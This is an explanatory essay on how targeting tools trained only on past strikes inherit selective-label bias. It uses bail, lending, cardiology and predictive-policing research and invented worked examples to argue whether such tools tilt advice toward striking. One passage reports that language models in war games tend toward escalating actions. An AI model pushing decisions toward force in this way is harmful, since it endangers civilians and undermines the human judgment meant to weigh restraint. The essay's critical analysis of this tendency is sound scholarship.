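# Selective labels in military targeting: what tools trained on past strikes cannot learn about not striking

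## What strike records contain and what they leave out

A data set has selective labels when it records outcomes only for the cases in which somebody chose a particular action. The standard example is bail, where a judge decides whether to release or detain a defendant before trial. If the judge releases the defendant, the court finds out whether he returns for trial and whether the police arrest him again, but nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. The label, meaning the recorded answer that a model learns to predict, is therefore missing for every detained defendant. A model trained on court files learns only from released defendants, although courts will use it on everyone who comes before them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions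 that use such tools.

Records of military strikes have a similar flaw. Armed forces use targeting tools, which are programs that recommend, rank or find targets, or ways to attack them, for a human to decide on. A tool that learns from past attacks is trained on strike records, which store what a force saw before a strike and what it estimated afterwards. These records cover some of what followed the strike, but little or nothing of what would have followed if the force had waited, captured the person, or used a non-kinetic measure (one without physical force, such as jamming or a warning). No published work appears to apply the theory of selective labels formally to targeting, so applying it here is an inference from courts and banks, and in places it fits poorly.

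### Where the idea comes from

D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits the term to Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They wanted to know whether a machine predicts misconduct better than judges do. Testing the machine on released defendants gives a skewed answer, because those defendants are not a random sample: judges picked them. (Their own partial remedy, contraction, exploits the fact that some judges release more people than others.)

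De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express the error in notation in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be the recorded facts of a case, Y the outcome, and D = 1 the decision that reveals the outcome, which here is release. A court wants P(Y | X), the chance of misconduct given the facts. Training on released defendants yields P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of misconduct given the facts and a judge's decision to release the defendant.

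The two quantities can differ because some kinds of defendant are never released. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release. The data then contain no outcomes for them, and any score a model gives them is extrapolated from defendants who were released.

Released and detained defendants can also differ because the judge knows things that the file lacks, a complication that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) includes in its account of the problem. Suppose two defendants have identical files, and the judge frees the one whose employer came to court to vouch for him. If he behaves well, a model trained on the files will link his good behavior to what his file contains, even though the employer's support was the better predictor.

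Training only on selected cases can make a model's predictions for other cases worse than chance. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive heart test. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 at predicting which tested patients would need a stent or bypass. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting serious cardiac events. The outcomes differ because untested patients have no test result to predict, but models trained on conditions that show clearly on the trace still scored 0.680 to 0.709. Schubert and colleagues suggest that doctors send a patient with a normal-looking trace for the test only when something else worries them, so a normal trace looks like a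 sign of disease among tested patients.

By analogy, suppose a force strikes ordinary-looking houses only when an informant has named them, and the informant's report never enters the training data. A model trained on those strikes could learn that ordinary-looking houses make good targets.

Researchers in several fields studied the selective labels problem before it had that name. Economists have long studied it as sample selection, for instance when they try to infer what work pays from the wages of people who chose to take jobs. Credit scorers use "reject inference" to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. A similar problem in medicine is verification bias, which arises when researchers can check a test's accuracy only in patients selected for a definitive examination. Schubert and colleagues trace it to work from 1983.

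### Potential outcomes

Statisticians handle the missing results by defining a potential outcome for each action that somebody could have taken. For a person proposed as a target, let Y(strike) be what follows a strike, Y(wait) what follows if the force holds off and keeps watching, and Y(capture) what follows an attempt to seize him. Y might be the number of people killed on all sides over the next month, or whether a planned attack took place. All of these outcomes are well defined for the same person on the same day, but only the one for the action actually taken is ever observed.

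| Case | Action taken | Y(strike) | Y(wait) | Y(capture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strike | Observable | Never observable | Never observable |
| B | Wait | Never observable | Observable | Never observable |
| C | Capture | Never observable | Never observable | Observable |

Each row has one cell that a force could fill in. Even when a result is "observable", somebody still has to look and write it down. In a data set made only of strikes, the last two columns are empty in every row.

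The notation also requires assuming, as D'Amour explains, that the outcome in each case depends only on the decision in that case. This is tolerable for small loans but doubtful in war, where killing a commander may change what his deputy does next. Y(wait) for the deputy would then depend on what happened to his superior.

A footnote in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes labels that exist for everybody but stay hidden from labels that come into being only when the decision-maker acts. Targeting has both. Whether a man belonged to an armed group is a fact about him even if nobody attacks him, and later intelligence might establish it. The label "strike succeeded" has no value for a man nobody struck. A developer who trains on the success label therefore cannot collect the missing labels for the people left alone, and has to ask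 instead what happened to them.

### One nomination from start to finish

A nomination is a person, object or place that an analyst or a machine puts forward as a possible target. An example is a man whom analysts suspect of moving weapons. Public US documents show roughly what happens to a nomination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out a six-phase cycle that runs from the commander's objectives to an assessment of results.

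*Nominated.* Once staff identify him as a potential target, they should open an electronic target folder, a set of linked pages that holds intelligence, planning and legal information about him. The X in the notation begins with this folder. If an analyst drops a lead before then, there may be no folder.

*Reviewed.* When the file meets a set standard, his name goes on a candidate list. Intelligence agencies may then vet the entry by checking that the file describes him correctly. Vetting is optional in the 2018 doctrine, which warns that doing it for every target would strain the agencies. A board or similar body then validates the candidate by checking him against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If he passes, he joins a list of approved targets, which may carry restrictions.

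The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) require staff who remove a target from the joint, restricted or prioritized list to write a remark stating why and when, so there is some record of targets that are set aside. The sample remark concerns someone removed because his death had been confirmed, and a model could learn nothing about restraint from a remark like that. The same standards tell commands to delete outdated lists or save them offline, since the database is "an operational active database and not a historical archive". A reason for removal can stay on an offline drive for years without ever becoming training data.

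Before the commander decides whether to strike, planners normally choose an aimpoint and work out which weapons or other means would suit the target. The database can hold the aimpoint with its coordinates and sources. The 2016 standards also provide for a reference point for non-lethal effects, stored in the same kind of record. NATO doctrine likewise defines a target as something against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal capability, so approving a target does not commit anyone to bombing it. For targets of opportunity, which commanders usually handle within the current day's operations, the file may hold less information from the start.

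After a strike, the military estimates what it hit and with what effect. This battle damage assessment is part of the last phase of the targeting cycle, in which staff judge how effective the earlier activities were. If the commander decided to wait, there is no strike to assess. Surveillance may continue and new reports may be added to the target's folder, but they don't become a record of the outcome until someone connects them to the decision, noting the date the force chose to wait and what happened over the following weeks.

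### Three different gaps

Missing rejections are nominations that analysts turned down and nobody kept as data. Israeli targeting data reportedly had this gap. A bank's data normally does not. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a lending problem in which the lender sees every applicant's financial history and lacks only repayment data for those it refused.

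An invented example shows the effect of losing the files on nominations that were not struck. Suppose analysts review 100 nominations, the force strikes 40, and assessors conclude that 36 of the 40 were valid targets. If the other 60 files survive, a statistician can say that between 36 and 96 of the 100 were valid, since anywhere from none to all of the 60 could have been. The range is wide, but it is correct if the assessors were right. If the 60 files are lost, the remaining records show a 90% success rate and give no sign that the 40 targets were selected from a larger group.

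Keeping records of rejected nominations also makes it possible to train a model that predicts the analysts' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this task has no selective-labels problem, because the decision is on record for every case. However, this approach assumes that the analysts' decisions are worth imitating. An analyst may have rejected a nomination by mistake, or because too few aircraft were available that day.

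Unlogged alternatives are results of waiting, capture or non-kinetic action that a force could have recorded but did not. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) distinguishes selective labels from related problems by the fact that rejection produces no observation. In lending, a loan that was never made cannot be repaid. Targeting is better placed in this respect, because a man who is not struck goes on living and may move weapons or turn out to run a hardware shop. If a force logged what such people did, its data would include a result for the action it took in every case it managed to follow.

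Logging such results is hard because hindsight distorts the value of waiting. *Gather or Act?* (2026), a paper on responding to faults and attacks in industrial systems, shows that labels assigned with knowledge of the true cause cannot identify a well-timed investigation as the best choice. The same logic applies to a house that might hold fighters or a family, where two days of watching would settle the question. Someone who already knows the answer will always judge the watching unnecessary. If the house held fighters, the two days look wasted, and if it held a family, it seems the force should never have considered a strike. To value the watching properly, the log must record what the force believed when it decided.

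No record can contain the unobservable comparison, which is what would have happened to a struck target if the force had not struck it. The same limit applies to every action, so no record can show what a strike would have done to a man whom soldiers captured. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Missing rejections and unlogged alternatives are record-keeping failures that an army could correct for new cases. Even with perfect records, analysts could only estimate the unobservable comparison from similar cases that received different treatment.

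### Why a strike is not a loan

Much of the mathematics of selective labels relies on a simplification that suits lending, which is to count a refusal as zero. In Wei's version, a lender gains 1 − c when a borrower repays, loses c when he defaults, and gets zero when it refuses the loan. With c at 0.8, a repaid loan is worth 0.2 and a default costs 0.8, so the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying exceeds 80%. Wei acknowledges that the cost of rejection is "unknowable" and that setting it to zero is harmless only if it is the same for everybody. Zero is reasonable for the bank's own books, but it leaves out the harm to the applicant, who may have lost a house or a business because of the refusal.

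Bail is similar to lending in this respect. A jailed defendant cannot skip his court date in the ordinary way and has little chance to commit a new crime outside jail, so detention nearly fixes the outcome that the tool predicts. Detention does its own harm, but the defendant can still be asked about it.

Y(wait) varies from target to target. Waiting may do no harm, lead to a larger network, reveal a mistaken identity, or end with a rocket landing on a school. A commander therefore needs to know whether Y(strike) is better than Y(wait) in the case at hand, and a high predicted chance of a successful strike is only an estimate of Y(strike).

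The difference also weakens a check that lenders can make. D'Amour once worked with a microlending company and found it easy to test a model wherever it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made the loan and the repayment data showed whether the model's warning was right. It was harder to test the model on applicants it would have accepted but the officers had refused. When a force carries out a strike that a targeting tool advised against, the outcome is recorded but only partly tests the advice. If the strike kills a family, the result supports the tool's advice. If it destroys a weapons store, the tool may still have been right, because another day's surveillance might have found three more.

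A strike can also destroy the evidence on which its label depends. After a capture, investigators can question the prisoner and examine his phone and papers, but an explosion may leave nothing that shows who was in the room. If assessors then rely on the intelligence that prompted the strike, the label "militant" only repeats the analysts' original judgment, and a model trained on it learns to reproduce that judgment.

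The nearest medical parallel is the care of unconscious patients after cardiac arrest. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) starts from the fact that treatment decisions determine whose recovery can be observed. When doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody learns whether he would have woken. The paper scores models in the ordinary way on cases whose outcome is certain. For the rest, it uses guesses from experts, who at least know who the patient was, and it acknowledges that those guesses are imperfect.

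## The case that learning from strikes taken pushes advice toward striking

A targeting tool that learns only from strikes a force carried out may recommend too many strikes, for any of four reasons. The training data may leave out the nominations that analysts rejected. Commanders may have chosen strikes based on information that was never recorded. Perhaps nobody measured what waiting would have achieved. And once a force uses the tool, the strikes it recommends become training data for the next version. Each of these problems could occur without the others, and different conditions would prevent each one.

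### Who makes the argument

No writer on targeting appears to have set out all four. The closest published argument is Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, which argues that AI targeting systems learn from earlier operations and so build in the mistakes of earlier wars. Its example is the signature strike, in which US forces attacked people because of how they behaved, without confirming who they were. Some of these strikes in Pakistan and Yemen targeted men because they were of military age and lived in a particular town. A tool trained on those campaigns could repeat the pattern. This argument is mainly about wrong labels, since it concerns men who were recorded as militants because they had been struck. The article does not consider what would have happened if US forces had left them alone, and it names no tool trained on those strikes.

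Suchman (2025), in *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, separates whether a weapon hits its target from whether the person or building was a legitimate target, two questions that military talk of "precision" tends to merge. She argues that automated analysis reproduces and amplifies the categories in its training data. If "strike succeeded" means only that the bomb hit the intended house, a model can learn to predict success without learning anything about whether that house was a legitimate target.

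The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote one of the main studies of feedback loops in policing, has also written about AI in war zones (Venkatasubramanian 2019). He objected that developers derive a rule for good decisions from past decisions that somebody marked right or wrong, which he called "entirely circular" in one sense. He also thought that judging such systems by their outcomes was the only workable way to manage their complexity.

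Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes mistaken strikes to a poor decision process, in which AI magnifies old faults such as reading ambiguous facts as confirmation. She also notes that language models in war games tend toward actions that escalate a conflict. That tendency would push advice toward force even in a tool that was not trained on strike records, so finding this bias in a real tool would not prove that strike records caused it.

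### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts nominate 1,000 people in a year. The files show strong signs of belonging to an armed group for 600 of them (type A) and weak signs for the other 400 (type B). Commanders strike 270 people of type A and 30 of type B. They pick those 30 because an informant has named each of them, but nobody records the tips. A case "goes well" if, over the next month, the person carries out no attack and no civilian dies.

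| | Type A | Type B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Strikes carried out | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Strikes that went well | 216 (80%) | 21 (70%) | 237 (79%) |
| Would go well if the force struck everyone | 480 (80%) | 100 (25%) | 580 (58%) |
| Would go well if the force waited in every case | 510 (85%) | 340 (85%) | 850 (85%) |

No real force would have the data in the last two rows. A model trained on the 300 strikes learns that strikes go well 80% of the time for type A and 70% for type B. It predicts 480 + 280 = 760 good outcomes, or 76%, for a campaign against all 1,000 people, but the true figure is 58%.

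Selection among type B people causes this entire 18-point error. Commanders struck the few against whom a strike was likely to work, and the model generalizes from those few to everyone of type B.

The missing comparison is a separate error. Even a force that knew the true 58% could not tell from it whether to strike, because it would not know that waiting goes well 85% of the time. Suppose the force strikes whenever the predicted chance of success is above 60%, and compare what it would do with better information:

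| What the force knows | Type A | Type B | Cases that go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's estimates | Strike | Strike | 580 |
| The true success rates of strikes | Strike | Wait | 820 |
| The true rates for strikes and for waiting | Wait | Wait | 850 |

Correcting the model for selection adds 240 good outcomes, and including the comparison adds another 30. The original commanders worked without a tool. If waiting works equally often for everyone, their 300 strikes and 700 waits went well in 832 cases, more than would have gone well with either the model or its corrected version.

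### Missing rejections

If the force kept no files on the 700 people it did not strike, developers would not know how common type B is among the nominations. Type B makes up 40% of the nominations but only 10% of the strikes, so developers using only the strike record would estimate a success rate of 79%, three points higher than the 76% the model predicts from the full list of nominations.

The problem is worse when the label is "militant" instead of "strike went well". A model can learn to tell militants from other people only if its training data contain both. If every case is a man the force struck and then counted as a militant, a model that always answers "militant" makes no mistakes in training.

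Deeks (2019) writes in *Detaining by algorithm* that a military would have to train software for wartime detention on data about both people who were threats and people who were not, and that it would be unlikely to test that data as rigorously as courts test the evidence for a conviction. Bridgeman (2019) adds that developers would need to know whether the authorities had been right to detain each person.

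Deeks's *Predicting Enemies* (2018) describes a missile-defense program that the US military built for the upper atmosphere, where it was reasonable to assume that every object was hostile. The program had no provision for holding fire. When the military later used it at lower altitudes, where the assumption was no longer true, it shot down two friendly aircraft. The program's designers built in the assumption, but a model trained only on confirmed targets could learn a similar one from its data.

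This mechanism weakens if the training data contain enough recorded mistakes. If assessors find and record that 60 of the 300 strikes hit the wrong people, the model has 60 negative examples to learn from. Developers can also find negative examples elsewhere, such as in footage of ordinary households. A tool trained on images that people labeled by hand may use no strike records at all. Treating every rejected nomination as a non-target would also end the shortage of negative examples, but it would introduce the opposite error, since some of the people analysts rejected were militants.

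Selective record-keeping can also favor failures. *Predicting Enemies* reports that in Iraq, the US government learned more from bombs that failed to explode than from bombs that went off, so it had its best data on the least effective weapons.

### Unrecorded information

In the invented example, the informant's tips cause most of the error. The model estimates P(success | type B, struck), which is 70%, but the force treats it as P(success | type B), which is 25%. Among the 370 type B people whom commanders did not strike, strikes would have succeeded in only 79 cases, or 21%.

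More data of the same kind would not help. Training on 30,000 type B strikes, all prompted by similar tips, would only narrow the model's margin of error around 70%.

Better judgment by commanders makes this error larger. If they had picked their 30 type B targets at random, about a quarter of the strikes would have gone well, and the model would have learned roughly the right success rate. But they chose skillfully, using information the model never received, so the record makes weak signs look like good grounds for a strike.

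Some of the theory assumes that this problem does not arise. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, by Valdrighi and colleagues, assumes that among applicants with the same recorded facts, the lender's decision is unrelated to whether they would repay. That is reasonable if a program makes the decisions from the file, but much less so if a commander has just spoken to an informant's handler.

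The bias disappears if staff put the tip in the file and developers train on it. It also disappears if the commanders' unrecorded reasons, such as which aircraft were free, are unrelated to success. The bias does no harm if the force consults the tool only about people an informant has already named, since 70% is the right figure for them.

The bias can also reverse. Suppose commanders strike weak-looking targets mostly in haste, because an attack seems hours away. Those strikes may go worse than strikes on type B people usually would, and the model would then underestimate how well striking type B people turns out.

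### No measured value for waiting

A model trained on strikes estimates only Y(strike), so somebody has to supply a value for Y(wait), perhaps through a threshold. Striking whenever the chance of success is above 60% amounts to assuming that waiting goes well 60% of the time. In the example, waiting goes well 85% of the time, but with this threshold the force strikes all the type A people, even though waiting would have been slightly better.

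Ordinary checks on performance can miss this. Valdrighi and colleagues give a parallel from lending. One measure of fairness, equality of opportunity, compares how often lenders accept creditworthy applicants in two groups. If a lender calculates it only from the applicants it accepted, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups and the gap is zero, no matter how the lender treated everybody else. Likewise, a force that reviews only its strikes will never find a case in which waiting worked.

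A cautious threshold removes the tilt toward striking. At 85%, the force would make the right choice in every case in the example, provided its predictions were accurate. At 95%, it would wrongly hold back strikes that had a 90% chance of going well. Even a 60% threshold would hold back strikes worth carrying out if waiting were more dangerous than people assume and went well only half the time.

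So the lack of a value for waiting can push advice either toward or away from striking. It pushes toward striking when whoever sets the threshold underrates waiting. That seems likely if strikes are the only actions whose results they regularly see, and even more likely if hindsight makes waiting look like lost time. But this is a guess about how officers think, and it does not follow from the mathematics of selective labels.

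### The retraining loop

A retraining loop begins when a model's advice determines which outcomes a force records and developers train the next model on those outcomes. In Proposition 3.1 of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues show how badly such retraining can go wrong.

The decision-maker in the proof uses a very simple model and is easiest to picture as a lender. Each applicant has one recorded feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and +1 for the other 10%. Every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a limit B. It gives each applicant the score θx and predicts that they will repay with probability σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx)). The lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0.

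If the lender had repayment data for everybody, the best value of θ would be 0. Raising θ improves the predictions for the 10% but worsens them for the 90%. The average penalty for wrong predictions is

0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)).

The penalty's slope is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every permitted θ, the slope is positive and the penalty is smallest at θ = 0. Every applicant then scores exactly 0, and the lender accepts them all.

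If θ starts anywhere above 0, the lender refuses everyone with x = −1, so it never observes 90% of the outcomes. The remaining 10% all repay, and the penalty on them alone, log(1 + e^(−θ)), falls as θ rises. Retraining therefore sets θ to B in one round, and it stays there. The two answers, 0 and B, are as far apart as the permitted range allows. If B is 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and refused applicants 0.7%, although every applicant would have repaid.

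Nothing about the applicants changes in this example, so the failure comes purely from the missing labels. (The paper also proposes a remedy, which trains the model against the worst case for the labels nobody saw.)

The proposition proves that retraining can end up far from the right answer. It does not support the claim that retraining pushes advice toward striking, because the error it describes is toward refusing. In targeting terms, the tool would recommend strikes on 10% of nominations and wrongly predict, with near certainty, that strikes on the other 90% would fail.

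Retraining on accurately recorded outcomes would correct the selection error in the invented example. Suppose that next year the force follows the model's advice and strikes 400 new people of type B, and only 100 of the strikes go well. Adding these to the original 30 gives 121 successes in 430 strikes, or 28%, and the next model advises against such strikes. Retraining can't correct advice to strike too seldom in the same way, because strikes that are not carried out add no outcomes to the record.

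The loop can run toward striking only if something keeps failures out of the data, and poor assessment could do that. Of the 400 new type B strikes, 300 go badly. If assessors mistake 200 of those for successes, they will record 300 successes, a rate of 75%, and the original 70% will appear about right.

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives three reasons to expect missed errors: users tend to defer to the system's output, the interface hides how the system produced it, and the pace leaves little time to cross-check. There is also evidence of missed harm from before such tools spread. Suchman cites Azmat Khan's investigation of more than 1,300 US assessments of reported civilian deaths from airstrikes between 2014 and 2018, which found failures to detect civilians and to investigate on the ground. Khan's findings concern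 airstrikes in general and do not show how often assessors misjudge strikes that a learning system recommended.

Even accurate assessments of past strikes would not show what would have happened if the force had waited. In the example, retraining lowers the estimate for type B but leaves the estimate for type A at 80%, which is correct, so the tool keeps recommending strikes on type A people. If the force follows that advice every time, it will have no type A cases in which it waited, so it cannot learn that waiting does slightly better.

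This feedback loop can form only if someone retrains the model on the force's own strikes. We need evidence about fielded systems to know whether any of them are retrained this way.

### What happened in predictive policing

The best-studied loops of this kind are in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to recommend where officers should patrol. Officers then record the crimes they find there, and the software uses those records to make its next recommendations.

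Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of predictive policing software, to drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population matched to the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but two areas with largely non-white, low-income populations had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Lum and Isaac calculated that if police had followed the algorithm throughout 2011, they would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents.

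So far the model had only copied a bias. To test whether the bias would grow, Lum and Isaac assumed, without measurements, that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra crimes back into the model. The gap between the forecasts for targeted places and those for other places then kept growing. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum later argued that the loop can also start from unbiased data, because even a representative record becomes unrepresentative once patrols follow the forecasts and find extra crime.

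*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the effect with an urn of colored balls. One officer covers two areas, each with its own color, and draws a ball each day to decide which to visit. When the officer finds a crime, another ball of that area's color goes into the urn. If the areas have identical crime rates, the long-run split of visits is random and depends on the starting number of balls of each color, so the system never learns that the areas are alike. If a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

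The simulations with Oakland data behaved the same way. For the two neighborhoods with the most recorded incidents, the correct split of patrols was 56.7% to 43.3%, but the urn sent every patrol to the first. Adding crimes reported by residents, weighted the same as crimes discovered by officers, reduced the error but did not remove it.

The urn goes wrong because it counts crimes without allowing for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the incidents police discover. For example, if police spend 90% of their time in one of the two areas, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover there. With this correction, the urn settled on the correct split. When the researchers filtered PredPol's inputs in a similar way, its forecasts also moved close to the right figures, though they stayed noisy.

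A targeting tool that ranks districts by the number of militants found in each could have the urn's flaw, but one that estimates the success rate per strike would not. No repair of this sort can help with an area that police never visit or a kind of target that a force never strikes.

Later work suggests that the strength of the loop depends on the algorithm and the data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems in simulations of Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios. PredPol was generally fairer and more accurate than the others, but its bias usually grew faster.

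A field trial gave more reassuring results. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) analyzed an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day officers were randomly assigned a patrol map drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests inside the marked areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were unchanged or lower.

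The trial does not refute the simulations, because its algorithm used burglaries and car crimes, which victims mostly report themselves. Police attention affects these records less than it affects drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues wrote that pessimism might be justified if developers used arrests or discretionary offenses instead. The trial also could not show whether the arrests under the analysts' maps were already biased.

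### From patrols to strikes

Policing resembles targeting most closely when a force decides where to look. *Predicting Enemies* foresees military algorithms that help officers choose which neighborhood to patrol or judge whether a building holds fighters. It also warns that police data on crime "hot spots" overrepresent places where officers already concentrate. The same could happen with drones. If a force watches one district more closely than others, its analysts will see more suspicious behavior there and nominate more people as targets. Commanders will then order more strikes there, and the next model may rank the district higher still. This could happen even if assessors judged every strike correctly, because the district might contain militants, but no more than its neighbors do.

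The comparison with policing is weaker when the decision is whether to strike. Officers can return to the same street the next day, and a city can check what they find against calls from residents or a health survey. A strike may kill the person whose later behavior would have shown whether he was a threat, and people living under bombardment may have no safe way to report a mistake to the force that made it. A false belief about targets could therefore last longer than one about crime.

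War could also break a feedback loop that would persist in a city. An armed group that keeps losing men in one district may leave it, and further strikes there would then miss the group. Bridgeman points out that signs of a threat can change quickly during a conflict, and shifting alliances can make old indicators point to the wrong people. A loop built on those indicators would stop confirming itself if somebody checked whom the strikes were now hitting.

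## The case that the missing outcomes need not favour striking

The opposing view is that gaps in strike records do little harm, or do harm in no consistent direction. Its supporters can argue that many targeting tools learn nothing from strikes and that people make the final decision. They can add that uneven records sometimes make striking look worse than it is, and that commanders without software learn from the same incomplete experience. Armed forces and their suppliers make the argument about human decisions, but much of the rest comes from research on policing and learning that was not about war.

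### Recognizing a target and predicting a result

Identifying an object is a different task from predicting what will happen if a force attacks it. To teach a program to recognize rocket launchers, developers can show it thousands of photographs in which people have outlined the launchers. Those outlines don't depend on whether anyone attacked the launchers, so the developers need no strike records.

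Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested whether labels like those that recognition software produces affected the decisions of 81 Australian officer cadets. Each cadet watched 12 short clips and decided whether to fire a simulated remote weapon at a person who might be holding a rifle, a camera or a phone. Some clips carried labels, and some of these were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, apparently because the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. An analyst who sees only a name and a score has less evidence to judge by, so the finding may not apply to lists of suspects.

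Some tools can supply reasons not to strike. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes software from Palantir, a US data company, that searches the area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals and housing. It also always checks the No Strike List, a worldwide register of civilian sites. Neither check needs records of past strikes. However, the list can be out of date, and a check that finds nothing may speed up approval.

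People are harder to label than launchers. Bruun and Bo, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that when fighters wear no uniform, a target profile has to rest on assumptions about their behavior. One might be that fighters use prepaid phone cards, which migrant workers also use. To test such a profile, developers need a list of known fighters, and a list taken from past strikes would have the same problem of selective labels.

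Even a tool that identified everything correctly would produce only a list of things to attack. The law of war allows a force to attack lawful targets but does not require it to. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, notes that forces often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot reach every target. He contrasts analysts who find 100 lawful targets a year with a system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. A force with that many targets could destroy far more without breaking the law. This argument is theoretical, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies without such tools would destroy less. If he is right, strikes could increase even with accurate labels.

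### People make the final decision

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, said in March 2026 that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and describe their systems as tools for analysts. An IDF spokesman said that an intelligence officer and a field commander must approve every target (Space War). A Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that targeting is "fundamentally a decision that a human should make". On this account, it does not matter that a model has no estimate of what would happen if the commander waited, because he and his advisers supply one.

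Experiments give the argument some support. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the expected collateral damage was high. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He found no sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

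Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after hearing from an algorithm or a human analyst. They estimate that in easier rounds where the algorithm was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for young, university-educated members of the public.

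They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds with an algorithm, or 229 of 516. That figure probably overstates distrust. The algorithm was right in about half of those rounds, so 229 rejections would mean cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct answers. The count seems to include cadets who already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change.

Distrust of software can also lead people to strike. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

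All these experiments measured how people made a choice they were given, and none tested whether people would think of an option that the software never displayed. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, treats undisplayed options as a separate problem from automation bias, in which a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the "triage trap", the software has already filtered out the alternatives. The commander can only approve or refuse the one target on the screen, and nobody has told him what waiting or choosing another target might achieve. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, supports this with examples but has no measurements of how often it happens.

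Faster targeting leaves people less time to notice a missing option. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform, let 20 people in a US Army corps do what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The Opinio Juris article on AI-enabled targeting mentions that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If 20 people shared the review at that rate, each target would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

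One anonymous Israeli source described spending about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, according to The Washington Times (2024). The IDF disputes the reporting, and Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. If reviews were that short, automation bias may not be the only cause, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also suggests fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets. Human review makes the gap in the data harmless only if the reviewer has enough time and information to consider not striking.

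### Records that make striking look worse

A force's records could also understate what its strikes achieve. Investigators may document the civilians a strike killed, but an attack that the strike prevented leaves nothing to document. A model trained on those records could recommend against worthwhile strikes.

People can also remember restraint that seems to have failed. David Deptula, a retired US general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that restrictive rules had once made US forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar. "How many people died because we didn't take them out that night?" he asked. He remembers the decision as a failure, although nobody can know the answer to his question.

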